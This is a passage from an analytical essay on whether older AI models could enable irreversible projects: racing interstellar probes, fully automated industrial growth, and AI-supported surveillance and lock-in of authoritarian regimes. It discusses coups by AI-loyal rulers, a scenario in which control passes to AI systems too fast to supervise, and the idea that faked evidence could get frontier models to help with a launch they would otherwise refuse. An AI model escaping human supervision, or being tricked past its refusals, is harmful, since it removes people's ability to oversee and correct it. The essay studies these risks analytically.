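Heller warns that small changes to the growth rate would greatly change these results. A trend from locomotives to spacecraft is also weak evidence about interstellar probes, and AI could change the rate. If speeds doubled every 18 months, the 22-year threshold would fall to about two years. No trip to another star could be that short, so launching later would mean arriving sooner until probes came close to the speed of light.

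Even if probe speeds improved slowly, a later probe would reach a star long before a very slow earlier one. In *On the first probe to transit between two interstellar civilizations*, the astronomer Graeme Smith (2022) imagines a first probe that needs 80,000 years to reach a nearby star, the same time the $15 million probe planned near Seattle would take. If engineers increased the speed of new probes each century by an amount equal to the first probe's speed, the first to arrive would be one launched 2,730 years after the original, and it would arrive 74,440 years before the original.

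A self-reproducing expansion is slower than its probes because they have to stop to make copies. If each copy of Freitas's probe took a thousand years to send off the next, and travelled ten light-years in between, the expansion would advance at less than 1% of light speed. If the early group never improved its design, everyone else could reflect for ten thousand years, launch directly to distant stars at 80% of light speed, and still reach almost everything more than about 100 light-years away first.

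### How much speed is worth buying

Sandberg also asks how a civilization should divide its resources between building probes and powering their launch, assuming it can turn matter entirely into energy. If it makes probes from a fraction f of its material and uses the rest to launch them, they travel at √(1 − f²) times the speed of light. Using half the material for probes gives 87% of light speed.

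To settle a whole sphere as quickly as possible, the civilization would send its fastest probes to the edge and slower ones to nearer places, so that they all arrived at the same time. If the fastest probes traveled close to light speed, about 27% of the material would go into probes and 73% into energy. These shares don't determine the total amount of material needed, but the next table shows why a modest amount would be enough.

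| Speed (share of light speed) | Kinetic energy, as a multiple of the energy in the probe's own mass | Arrival after a light signal, over 100,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.15 | 100,000 years |
| 80% | 0.67 | 25,000 years |
| 87% | 1 | 15,500 years |
| 99.5% | 9 | 500 years |
| 99.995% | 99 | 5 years |

Going from 87% to 99.5% of the speed of light takes nine times the energy and saves about 15,000 years. The next increase in speed takes eleven times as much energy again and saves only 500 years. Dust and radiation would probably destroy the probe before energy ran out. Sandberg concludes that reaching high speeds would use only a very small part of the resources within reach.

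Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, describes a more wasteful race. He assumes that whoever lands first keeps a star, that settlers want different things, and that expansion lasts long enough to favour some kinds of settler over others. Under these assumptions, the fastest settlers end up at the frontier, and any who stop to enjoy a star's resources fall behind. Settlers at the frontier use those resources to launch seeds, and on average only one seed from each star survives to settle another.

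This kind of selection needs many generations. A civilization that can launch directly across the galaxy might need only one or two, too few for selection to have much effect. Hanson's model also does not estimate what fraction of all resources the race would consume.

Racers could still waste a lot by sending more probes instead of faster ones. Suppose two groups each own half a galaxy and compete for an empty one, and each wins a share in proportion to what it spends. In this standard contest model, each does best by spending half of what it owns. They end up dividing the empty galaxy equally, which they could have agreed to do without spending anything. The result assumes that extra spending always wins more territory. That might be true of extra probes if many fail on the way, but it is hardly true of extra speed when probes already travel near the maximum.

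Sandberg expects the richer group to win an open race between equally advanced groups. It can send the same probes to the same places and use its extra resources to make them faster. A weaker group therefore has a reason to launch in secret before its rivals' technology matures. Someone who wanted to break a long reflection would be in much the same position.

Nearby stars could help a slower group catch up. In one of Sandberg's examples, a rich group heads for a destination 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. A slower group would need 361 years to get there directly, but if it first collects material from the stars around it, it can launch a faster probe and arrive after 214. The example assumes that a star is useful as soon as it is reached. Sandberg cites an earlier estimate that putting a star's resources to use takes about 40 years, and adding those years would make the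 slower group arrive second. Over much longer distances, a 40-year delay would matter little.

### The first mover in the Solar System

Flight speed matters much less inside the Solar System, where even ordinary spacecraft reach most places within years. An early builder's advantage there comes from growth. *How to make the future better* warns that a country or company could use a temporary technological lead to take unowned resources and gain permanent material superiority. If a Dyson swarm doubles every seven months, a builder with a two-year lead has about eleven times the capacity of the next. The leader could also put collectors closer to the Sun and shade everyone else's.

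This lead would last only if rivals started late and grew no faster. Anyone with the same technology would have a strong reason not to wait two years. A rival that started two years behind but doubled every five months would catch up in another five years, if the leader had left it enough material. Shading would not guarantee the lead either, because a later builder with more heat-resistant collectors could place them even closer in.

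Better design can therefore undo a lead in the Solar System only while some resources remain unclaimed. A leader who already has machines on every useful asteroid can keep those asteroids without growing further. Latecomers have far more room in interstellar space.

### Holding a star and catching up by radio

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggests that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, their first owners could keep them indefinitely. Sandberg assumes that nobody can profitably take a settled star, partly because its owner could destroy the resources rather than surrender them. Beren, the blogger who designed the sturdier intergalactic probe, adds that invaders take a lot of resources to send because they have to carry fuel for braking (quoted in *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?*, 2026).

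These arguments apply better to an established civilization than to a probe that has just landed. 80,000 Hours' *War in space*, for example, imagines two civilizations that each use every star in their own galaxy. Freitas's seed would double only every 52 years. If a seed with the same starting size landed 500 years later but doubled every year, it would outgrow the first within about ten years. The early settler might still destroy what it could not keep, so arriving first at a nearby star is an advantage but doesn't guarantee possession.

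An early settler could also receive better designs from home by radio, which travels faster than any probe. Suppose a supporter at home sends the plans for a new probe on the day others launch it at 80% of light speed. A colony x light-years away receives the plans after x years, and the probe passes after 1.25x years, so the colony has x/4 years to build a copy and stay ahead. At 100 light-years, it has 25 years, which might be enough for a fast factory. Freitas's factory takes 500 years to build a probe, so it would have to be 2,000 light-years away.

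The earlier group would then have a better starting position, and the later group would no longer have an advantage from its design. But this works only if the supporter can get the plans and the colony can make whatever the new design requires.

### Overtaking ends the restraint

Everyone else would have to launch their own probes, beginning the kind of irreversible project they had agreed to postpone. They could limit the damage by programming the probes only to occupy a star and wait for instructions. This programming would add almost nothing to a probe's mass. But an order to withdraw would take 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, and by then the probes might no longer obey it.

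Latecomers might instead try to destroy the early probe. An interceptor that didn't have to brake could be much lighter than a settling probe, but it would have to find a small, dark object between the stars. The early probe would be easier to see when it fired its engine to slow down, but the interceptor would need to be nearby already.

The frontier models might also refuse to help launch a faster probe. Their developers could add an exception for responding to somebody else's launch, but then anyone who could fake evidence of a launch could get the models' help with their own. Leaving out the exception would make this abuse harder, but it would also make overtaking much less likely.

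If the early probes are slow and rivals are willing to launch, a better-designed probe can reach distant targets first even if it leaves centuries or even millennia later. It may not overtake them on the way to the nearest stars, because rivals have only a few years to respond. An older AI model that could design a slow but working probe might therefore be good enough to claim a few nearby stars but not the galaxy. But if everyone else kept to the reflection, even a very slow probe would face no competition.

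## An economy in which machines build the machines

An AI model could improve the plans for a lunar factory or a Dyson swarm, but somebody would still have to own the rockets, mines and power stations. AI that could do all human work, including physical work, would weaken the distinction between having AI and having industrial resources. It could run the mines, smelters and chip plants that supply its own robots, and use the output to build more of them. An actor with such a model could use it to build an industrial base, given some initial resources and enough time.

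*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. Today a doubling takes decades. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, assumes no superintelligence and no new technology beyond the automation itself. But he does assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. In August 2026 he thought existing systems were not close to that, and his own attempts to automate his job had failed.

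### How fast an economy can copy itself

An input-output table lists what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity that aluminium smelters buy and the aluminium that aircraft makers buy. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points. The Census Bureau now surveys American businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles the answers into tables. The newest detailed tables are for 2017. Companion tables list the machines and buildings that each industry owns.

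With both sets of tables, Binder could work out how much steel, machinery and construction a new steel mill takes, how much it takes to make that machinery, and so on. Von Neumann, whose self-copying machine inspired the lunar factory, also worked out how fast an economy like this can grow. As *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) explains, a planner chooses how much of each process to run so that the total output of every good is at least ρ times its total input. The largest achievable ρ is the economy's maximum growth factor. If it is 1.5, everything can grow by 50% per period.

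A simple example economy makes two products, steel and machines. Making ten tonnes of steel uses up one tonne of steel and wears out two machines. Making ten machines uses up eight tonnes of steel and wears out one machine. The table shows a year that begins with 100 tonnes of steel and 50 machines.

| Activity | Steel used (tonnes) | Machines worn out | Output at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
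| Steelmaking | 20 | 40 | 200 tonnes of steel |
| Machine-building | 80 | 10 | 100 machines |
| Total | 100 | 50 | twice the starting stock |

Both stocks double, so ρ is 2, and no other plan could keep both growing faster than that. If more of the machines made steel, the economy would end the year with extra steel and too few machines to use it.

This economy grows fastest with two tonnes of steel for every machine. If it starts with a different mix, it has to correct the mix before it can grow at that rate. Economists have proved "turnpike theorems" showing that, over a long enough period, the best plan for almost any goal is to reach the fastest-growing mix, stay with it, and switch to the desired product only near the end. Someone who wanted solar collectors or probes would therefore spend most of the time building machines that build machines.

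Now suppose that making ten tonnes of steel or ten machines also takes one worker a year. The economy needs 30 workers in the first year, 60 in the second and 120 in the third, but it can't manufacture more workers as it can machines. With only 30 workers, output stays at its first-year level. If robots replaced the workers, and each robot lasted a year and took the same inputs to make as a machine, growth would slow from 100% to 56% a year but could continue.

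### Doubling in about a year

Binder's essay applies this method to 402 American industries. His technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses the 398 that fit the calculation and adds two more, one for robots and one for computing. It prices a humanoid robot at $30,000. Working almost nonstop in place of people who earn $30 an hour, the robot would do about $260,000 of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. A server costing $425,000, including its share of the building and cooling, would do the mental work of about 130 workers. The number of workers depends on how much computation a human brain does, and plausible estimates of that span a factor of 10,000.

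The table gives doubling times in months, calculated from the growth rates in the series. Each row includes the costs from the rows above it and adds another.

| Costs included | Factories keep today's hours | Factories run day and night, with normal stoppages | Machines never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials, machines and buildings | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| More expensive mining and energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
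| Delivery and construction delays | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Consumption, at a rate people might choose | 36 | 26 | 15 |

The delays average one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Tesla put up its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one or two years. Delays hold back an economy that grows this fast, because materials sitting in an unfinished factory could have doubled elsewhere in the meantime.

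Consumption slows growth more than anything else in the table. In the essay, Binder finds that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. Americans now consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out things. Extra factories would be no use today because nobody would be free to work in them, which is the main reason an automated economy could grow so much faster than the present one with the same techniques.

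The fastest-growing economy would also produce a very different mix of things. Machinery would rise from about 1% of output to 17%, and construction from 5% to 20%. Robots and data centres together would make up only about 2%.

In Binder's own series, the doubling time for factories running day and night rises from 11 months to 18 if robots cost ten times as much and replacing a worker takes ten times as much computing. That is a substantial slowdown, although Binder concludes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would make no significant difference. An older model might need more robots or more computing to do the same job, so an economy that relied on it would still grow, but more slowly. The model's computing costs would also keep falling, as they have for earlier models.

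These are the fastest rates that the 2017 techniques allow, and Binder thinks an economy designed for robots would grow faster. Vasco Grilo, reposting a podcast episode about the work, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), objected that Binder had shown an industrial explosion to be possible but said very little about how likely it was. This is a fair criticism of the forecast, but it matters less here because a single determined actor only needs such an explosion to be possible.

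### Starting from today's factories

The existing economy produces the wrong mix of goods for machines to build machines. It makes plenty of food and furniture, but few machine tools and hardly any robots that could replace a worker. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the transition with a simpler table of 71 sectors and keeps consumption at or above its present level.

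Machinery and metals double within months, because the economy starts with so little of them. Electricity takes much longer, because it is already a large industry and power stations need a lot of equipment relative to their output. In the essay, electricity output doubles in about four years and again in another two. The number of robots rises from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. Scrapping existing buildings and equipment for parts would save a few months at most, since most are in use or are things like houses.

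Binder also works through a simpler case, more useful for thinking about a private actor, in which investors build a separate, fully automated sector inside an ordinary economy. The sector reinvests everything it makes and receives a steady I dollars a year from outside. If reinvestment alone makes its capital grow at rate g, its capital after t years is (I/g)(e^(gt) − 1). The outside money matters mainly at the beginning, because reinvestment soon adds more than the investors do.

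If investors put in 13% of American output each year, about what the country now spends on physical capital, the automated sector would match the rest of the economy in about five years. With 0.1%, it would take about twelve, so investing 130 times less would add only seven years. At the present size of the US economy, 0.1% is about $30 billion a year, which several companies could afford. But the sector would have to work as a whole from early on and buy whatever it could not yet make.

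### Directing people before replacing them

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar had estimated a similar speed using rougher methods in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They expect AI to learn office work before physical work, because data about physical tasks are expensive to collect and the physical world is unpredictable. Their scenario therefore starts with a stage in which AI directs human workers.

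In that stage, workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI advises each of them and coordinates whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better instructions would double what each worker produces, better management would triple that, and former office workers would double the number of people available for physical work. Multiplying these factors gives twelve, which they round to ten. The forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* suggests this could happen within a few years. The factors are rough estimates. The tripling, for instance, comes from comparing top firms with average ones, and some top firms may owe their results to better machines or products, which advice alone would not supply.

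In the second stage, robots replace the workers and start building more robots. The third stage would use very small machines, which could copy themselves much faster.

For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar start with the output and physical capital of American manufacturing. Citing the BEA, they give output in 2022 as $2.6 billion and physical capital as $5.4 billion, but both figures must be in trillions. Manufacturing makes up about a tenth of the American economy, which produced about $26 trillion that year. The appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which also uses BEA data, puts all private equipment and structures in the country at about $27 trillion, and manufacturers could easily own a fifth of that, or $5.4 trillion.

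The slip does not change the result, which depends only on the ratio. Factories produce their own value in about two years, so if they made nothing but more factories, their number would double in about that time. Doubling would take about 17 months if each new factory started producing immediately. Davidson and Hadshar then estimate a doubling time of about a year, after allowing for slow construction and labour costs, which lengthen it, and for night shifts and better management by AI, which shorten it.

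Davidson and Hadshar's second method is to estimate how soon a robot would earn back its cost. A robot that works day and night under expert direction might do $240,000 worth of work a year and cost $100,000, so it would pay for itself in five months. After including the cost of the factories that build the robots and removing the cost of human engineers and managers, they again get a doubling time of about a year. They trust this method less than their first. In the same appendix they also say the first doublings might take a few years, so their one-year figure is less certain than it looks.

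Binder's estimate is much more detailed, but the two estimates are not fully independent. Both rely on American government data about today's factories, and Binder was one of two people who suggested the first method to Davidson and Hadshar. The agreement between the estimates mostly shows that the answer does not depend on the fine detail of the tables.

### Seventeen doublings

A business that owned one hundred-thousandth of the world's industry would add about $160 million of value a year, since world manufacturing adds roughly $16 trillion. It would have to double in size about 17 times to match all of today's world industry. That would take about 17 years at one doubling a year, or 28 years at one every 20 months.

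AI-directed workers would provide only a small part of the growth needed, because a tenfold increase is just over three doublings. The rest would require machines that can build and run the next set of machines.

Other economies would be growing too. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) points out that when every economy grows at the same exponential rate, each keeps its share. An actor with a hundred-thousandth of the world's industry would still have a hundred-thousandth after 17 doublings if everyone else's industry had also doubled 17 times. Its share rises only while its industry grows faster than the rest. The next table assumes that the actor's industry doubles every year.

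| Doubling time for everyone else | Years until the actor equals everyone else combined | Everyone else's industry by then, compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| no growth | 17 | the same |
| 23 years (3% a year) | 17 | 1.7 times |
| 2 years | 33 | 100,000 times |
| 18 months | 50 | 10 billion times |
| 1 year | never | – |

The third and fourth cases could not happen on Earth. The world now uses energy at an average rate of about 19 terawatts, and Forethought puts the sunlight reaching Earth at about 200,000 terawatts. At today's energy use per unit of output, a solar-powered economy would need all of that sunlight after about 13 doublings. A small actor can therefore overtake everyone else on Earth only if most of them hardly grow.

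A lead in technology could produce such a gap for a while. A reader of the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that even a small nation could pull ahead if it started months or years before others and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. Forethought is more doubtful, because countries that are behind can copy what the leader had to invent. It also considers the possibility that growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, in which case a small actor on its own would fall further behind.

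During a long reflection, frontier models that refuse to help with irreversible projects could still run ordinary factories. The rest of the world could then automate with better models than the actor's, and would start with nearly all of the world's industry.

An actor needs a large share of the world's power to dominate other people, but only a fixed amount of energy to launch a probe. Armstrong and Sandberg's figures imply that sending a small fusion-braked probe to another galaxy at half the speed of light would take about eight hours of today's world energy supply. An actor could supply that after 17 doublings, even if its share of the world's power had never grown. It would still need a working replicator and an enormous launch track.

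### Where growth could stall

Some tasks may be hard to automate, but Binder argues that people freed from all other tasks could do them. If one task in 20 still needs a human, output can grow 20-fold before the economy runs short of workers, and by then somebody will probably have automated that task too.

Twenty-fold growth is a little over four doublings, though, and the small actor needs 17. If it starts with 1,000 employees and people still have to do a twentieth of the work after 17 doublings, it will need about 6.5 million employees. Tasks that still need people hold back growth just as imported parts hold back a lunar factory, so automating the last few percent of the work matters far more to an actor that starts small than to a country that already employs millions.

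Such tasks are most likely to remain in physical work. Binder argues that AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, because remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already require spatial reasoning and prediction. He also notes that people have worked through remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, so the hardware is good enough. But the people operating those arms have a lifetime of experience handling objects. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to take on physical work later than remote work, which seems a safer assumption. If they are right, a model could pass the threshold for office work and still be unable to keep a smelter running.

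A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought that the difficulty of doubling production of the most advanced chips every year might be the main limit, because the industry is complex and its equipment takes a long time to deliver. Binder answered that chips make up only a small part of the capital the economy needs, but he admitted that he had not studied the question in detail and that one of his larger sectors could contain a hidden bottleneck. His answer covers the cost of chips but not the reader's objection about how long it takes to expand production. Another reader suggested that less advanced chips would be easier to scale up, which would help an actor whose older model could run on them.

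No company or country makes advanced chips entirely by itself. A factory on Earth, unlike one on the Moon, can buy them from someone nearby and pay with something it makes. But its purchases would have to double each time the factory doubled, and sellers could refuse.

Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so the economy would keep growing even if scarce ore made metals much more expensive. But it would use up most of the remaining oil by growing about fourfold. Binder calculates that replacing fossil fuels with solar panels and batteries would lengthen the economy's doubling time from 11 months to about 18. He included four hours of storage, but later agreed with a reader that this would not make solar power reliable, so the true doubling time is probably longer.

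People also disagree about how far forecasts can rely on the history of shortages. In the discussion under *The Industrial Explosion*, one argument is that efficiency, substitution and better mining have always overcome shortages. One reader replied that for most of history, the food the land could produce limited the population.

A small actor faces a different problem, because other people own the land and the mineral deposits. An actor that starts with one hundred-thousandth of the world's energy use, about 190 megawatts, would need about 195 gigawatts after ten doublings. At ten watts per square metre, a reasonable average for a solar farm, that would take an area nearly the size of Wales. After 17 doublings, it would take an area larger than Algeria. The actor could buy its first sites and ore on the open market, but long before the 17th doubling it would need to control a country or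 get permission from several.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption to delay growth across society. Binder thinks that AI workers would spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains, and that a few years of delay matter little when the arrival date of AGI is uncertain by decades. A speaker in *AI in 2040*, a podcast from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, says that adoption so far looks extraordinarily fast. That experience comes mostly from software, which people can install without any construction.

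An actor with its own factories could avoid most of this delay. One reader asked Binder who would buy the output of an economy that doubled so quickly, but an actor building a Dyson swarm would not need customers because it would use the output itself.

Regulation might stop growth altogether. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) assess nine arguments against growth of at least 30% a year, and regulation is among those they take most seriously. They think it could keep growth down, but only if governments around the world cooperated for a long time while AI became cheaper to train. They see about an even chance that widespread automation will happen and be followed by such growth this century. Binder expects at least one country to allow such growth, because that country would become far richer than the others within a few years. Forethought's *Three Types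 of Intelligence Explosion* suggests that countries with a strong industrial base and permissive rules, such as China and the Gulf states, would be well placed if growth included chip production.

A world in a long reflection would already have the kind of cooperation that Erdil and Besiroglu consider difficult. If it could hold back every irreversible project for centuries, it could probably also stop someone from covering an area the size of Wales with solar panels. But it might not want to ban automated industry, which is reversible and could make everyone rich. Inspectors would have to distinguish a factory complex that will eventually make houses from one that will make probes. The turnpike theorems imply that the two would look much the same until late in their growth, because until then both would mainly be making machines.

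### When an older model is enough

Binder's calculation assumes production methods from 2017 and workers no better than humans. If it is roughly right, building an industrial base requires AI above a capability threshold, and a model that has passed the threshold remains good enough after better ones appear. An unrestrained older model would therefore be enough for a state or large company with factories, land and a couple of decades, or for an investor with $30 billion a year and a government willing to host the project.

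A model below the threshold might help human workers produce several times as much, but the actor would still have to recruit more people with every doubling. Whether a model has passed the threshold depends mostly on its physical skill. Over a reflection lasting centuries, models that have passed it would eventually count as old.

Starting capital remains the bottleneck for a small group with no industry, because the group has nothing to double. A group that started with a thousandth of the industry of the actor in the example would need ten more doublings, or at least another ten years, to reach the same size.

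The actor needs a newer model when it has to grow faster than others. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robots would double in number between one and five times before cheaper production doubled their growth rate, and a better designer could make that happen sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that duckweed can double its mass in less than 48 hours, so physics allows much faster copying than Binder's factories could manage. If the rest of the world used frontier models to double its industry every few months, an actor that still doubled once a year would have a smaller share of world industry each year. If nobody shut it down first, it could still build enough industry for a launch.

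## A regime meant to last for ever

Probes can't be recalled once they have left, but a regime is irreversible only if it lasts. East Germany's communist party ruled for forty years, yet the country ceased to exist within a year of the fall of the Berlin Wall. A ruler who wants a more lasting regime needs lock-in, a situation in which some feature of the world, such as who rules, will very probably persist for an extremely long time.

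A regime meant to last for ever has to watch people, make them obey, and keep its aims the same after its founders are gone. AI already does much of the watching but very little of the enforcing, and nobody has yet used it to preserve a government's aims.

### Watching people

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, needed a lot of labour. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs's finding that about 189,000 people in a country of 16 million were informers in 1989. The Stasi-Mediathek, the online library of the Stasi archive, gives the same total and adds that about 173,000 worked for the counter-intelligence units. Informers reported on anything from private remarks to organised political activity. The Stasi also had about 91,000 full-time employees, so roughly one East German in 57 worked for it in some way. At that ratio, watching today's world would take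 more than 140 million people.

Software can now do the listening and reading cheaply. A person speaks about 16,000 words a day, or 21,000 tokens. At $0.04 per million tokens, the price MacAskill and Moorhouse give for a model better than GPT-3.5, a model could read everything one person said for about 30 cents a year. Doing this for all 16 million East Germans would cost about $5 million a year, excluding microphones and transcription. Such a model would still miss much that a neighbour would understand.

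Censors in China have already made this change. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, people used to monitor posts and delete the ones officials disliked. By 2023 the country had 1.05 billion internet users, far too many for people to monitor, and the platforms WeChat, Weibo and Douyin had turned to AI that scans text, pictures and video as users post them.

The best evidence that AI surveillance reduces unrest comes from Chinese police purchases. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies. They compared these with 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020, sorted by prefecture, the level of government below the province.

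When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. About 18 more incidents were followed by 0.7 more contracts, and the average prefecture signed 1.7 a quarter. Rapid economic growth, for example, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so Beraja and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the unrest predicted by local weather and by protests elsewhere in China that day. The effect was then larger, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

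They also used the weather to test whether the purchases reduced unrest, because police buy the most AI where they expect trouble, which would make a simple comparison between places misleading. When the weather favoured unrest, less of it followed in prefectures whose police had already accumulated more AI. AI bought by public banks, hospitals and schools made no such difference. Police forces that bought more AI later hired fewer staff, and a larger share of their staff worked in skilled desk jobs.

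The same agencies bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest, so the software may not be the only cause of these effects. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability. But the software, though narrow and from before 2020, reduced both unrest and the need for police. The purchases also improved the technology. Within two years of its first contract from police in an area with above-average unrest, a company was producing about 49% more software, some of it for ordinary businesses.

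Governments of many kinds now use such tools. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems, including American number-plate readers, British facial-recognition vans and the Russian system Sfera. They write that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of surveillance, but their qualitative comparison does not measure the saving.

A system that watches everyone still has to pick out the few people who threaten the regime. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that better AI will never solve this problem. Suppose one person in ten thousand is a real threat and the system judges 99% of people correctly. In a city of a million, it flags 99 of the 100 real threats along with about 10,000 innocent people. The police can either pursue everyone on the list and create new enemies, or demand stronger evidence and miss some of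 the real threats.

The arithmetic is right, but it does not show that the problem is permanent. A second check, equally accurate and independent of the first, would clear all but about 100 of the innocent people and still catch 98 of the opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian reply that checking creates a bottleneck because people have to do it. A capable model could do the checking instead, although two checks that rely on the same data will often make the same mistakes.

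Their argument about behaviour is stronger. People who know that software is monitoring them invent slang, leave their phones at home and pretend to be loyal, while local officials adjust the figures to please their superiors. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes a study of Chinese censorship in which AI became less accurate as repression increased. Accuracy fell most during crises, when people showed what they really thought, so a regime's software may fail when the regime most needs it.

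Ineffective surveillance can also hurt an autocracy's economy. *AI-tocracy dynamics* (Gomes, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a harsh autocracy can coexist with rapid progress in AI only if its surveillance is effective. Otherwise, more autocracy goes with declining AI and lower output.

An older model is good enough to monitor people at least as well as past police states did. A state willing to recruit one person in 57 could even do this without AI. A newer model would catch more opponents, but a ruler would not have to wait for one.

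### Making people obey

Jie (Jason) Lian, one of the two researchers who made the argument about false alarms, has since argued in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026) that "seeing is not enforcing". After the software has found somebody, a ruler still relies on coercion, and the people who carry it out can work slowly, change sides or refuse.

East Germany fits this argument. Robert Gerald Livingston, a former American diplomat in Berlin, writes in *The Stasi at Home and Abroad* (2014) that the Stasi watched people and suppressed discontent very efficiently. After the 1953 uprising, there was little sign of dissent until almost the end. Yet the state collapsed when the Soviet Union withdrew its support. The Stasi still had its informers, but the regime had ultimately relied on Soviet force to stay in power.

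Iran's rulers survived a similar test in January 2026. They had installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but Anastasopoulos and Lian note that the cameras did not keep millions of people from protesting in all 31 provinces. The government held on by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and more than thirty thousand people may have died. The crackdown depended on enough armed men obeying orders, since cameras could not have done their job.

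A ruler could use AI to watch the enforcers too. Officials who delay orders, leak documents or refuse to cooperate have long protected democracy. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, expects AI surveillance to root them out unless democracies create new legal protections. If so, Lian's henchmen would have fewer chances to shirk unnoticed.

China used a system called Zero Trust to look for corruption among its officials. The system compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and favouring relatives (Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*). In 2019 local governments began to abandon it under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored, whom the ruling party still needed to run the country.

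Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, point out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and a large workforce, which spreads some power through society. If AI systems loyal to one person could do all these jobs, the ruler would no longer need these people, and strikes and civil disobedience might no longer work. The ruler could replace even close allies, whom dictators have always had to keep satisfied.

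Gunitsky explains that dictators usually prefer loyal subordinates to able ones, because a general who can win wars can also lead a revolt. As a result, their states are badly run. An AI workforce could in principle be both able and obedient, which would end this trade-off.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies the same reasoning to whole societies, without assuming a would-be dictator. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. Pay for human work has made up about 60% of American output for over a century. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have much less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Even brutal systems have eventually collapsed when they failed to meet basic needs, and automation could remove that limit too.

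The two arguments differ over who would end up with the power. Davidson and colleagues worry mainly about a ruler whose machines do exactly as they are told. Kulveit and colleagues also consider the possibility that AI systems work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise, so that control passes to the systems. The ruler would then lose influence too, and automation would have replaced the problem of disobedient henchmen with the harder problem of controlling the AI systems.

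Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier see a problem that would arise earlier. Somebody has to maintain and retrain the AI, and a ruler cannot judge that work, so a few engineers could decide which warnings reach the ruler. They call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who came to choose emperors. When technology workers began to leave Russia in 2022, the government tried to keep them by subsidizing their mortgages and exempting them from military service.

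The engineers may also be foreigners. Most autocracies cannot build frontier models, so they have to rent them. In June 2026 the American government barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched the models off for everyone until the government lifted the order on 30 June. A ruler who relied on such a model for half the civil service's work could lose that capacity overnight. Nobody abroad can switch off an older model that runs on the ruler's own computers, so it may be more useful for preserving the regime than a better model that somebody else controls.

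Davidson and colleagues write about AI that surpasses the best human experts in the fields that matter most for seizing power. For a ruler who already has full control and only wants to keep it, less capable AI may be enough, as long as it can do the daily work of officials, police and soldiers. The ruler would also need a great many robots, which an automated economy could build.

Existing models are not good enough to replace human enforcers, so rulers still depend on people, however good their surveillance is. Once models with the necessary physical and office skills are old, an older model will be good enough, provided that it is reliably loyal. But *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), also from the Carnegie Endowment, emphasizes that AI helps citizens organise and expose corruption. If those citizens had access to frontier models, an older model would have to control people who were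 getting better advice than the ruler.

### Keeping the aims unchanged

In his 2008 essay *The Totalitarian Threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan identified succession as the weak point of past totalitarian states. Stalin and Mao maintained their systems until they died, but their successors believed in those systems less and relaxed them. A regime with human rulers would need dozens of successions to last a thousand years, and any one of them could change its course.

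East Germany's fall also followed a succession, though it was in Moscow, where Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. Most of East Germany's own leaders stayed from 1945 until 1989, and Erich Mielke ran the Stasi for over 32 years. North Korea is a better counterexample, because power there has passed from father to son twice without much change. But a regime meant to last for ever would have to repeat that dozens of times.

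In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky lists death among several sources of change that technology could remove. He imagines "digital people", computer simulations of human minds that would not age. A digital ruler would never need an heir. If nobody died and there was no room for more people, new generations with new ideas would not replace the population either.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the fullest argument that a regime could last. They argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen aim for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. By AGI they mean roughly what Binder does: AI that can do every task as well and as cheaply as a person. They do not assume superintelligence, and they think AI well below human level in some areas might be enough. They do not claim that anyone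 will build such an institution, or that building one would be possible as soon as AGI arrived.

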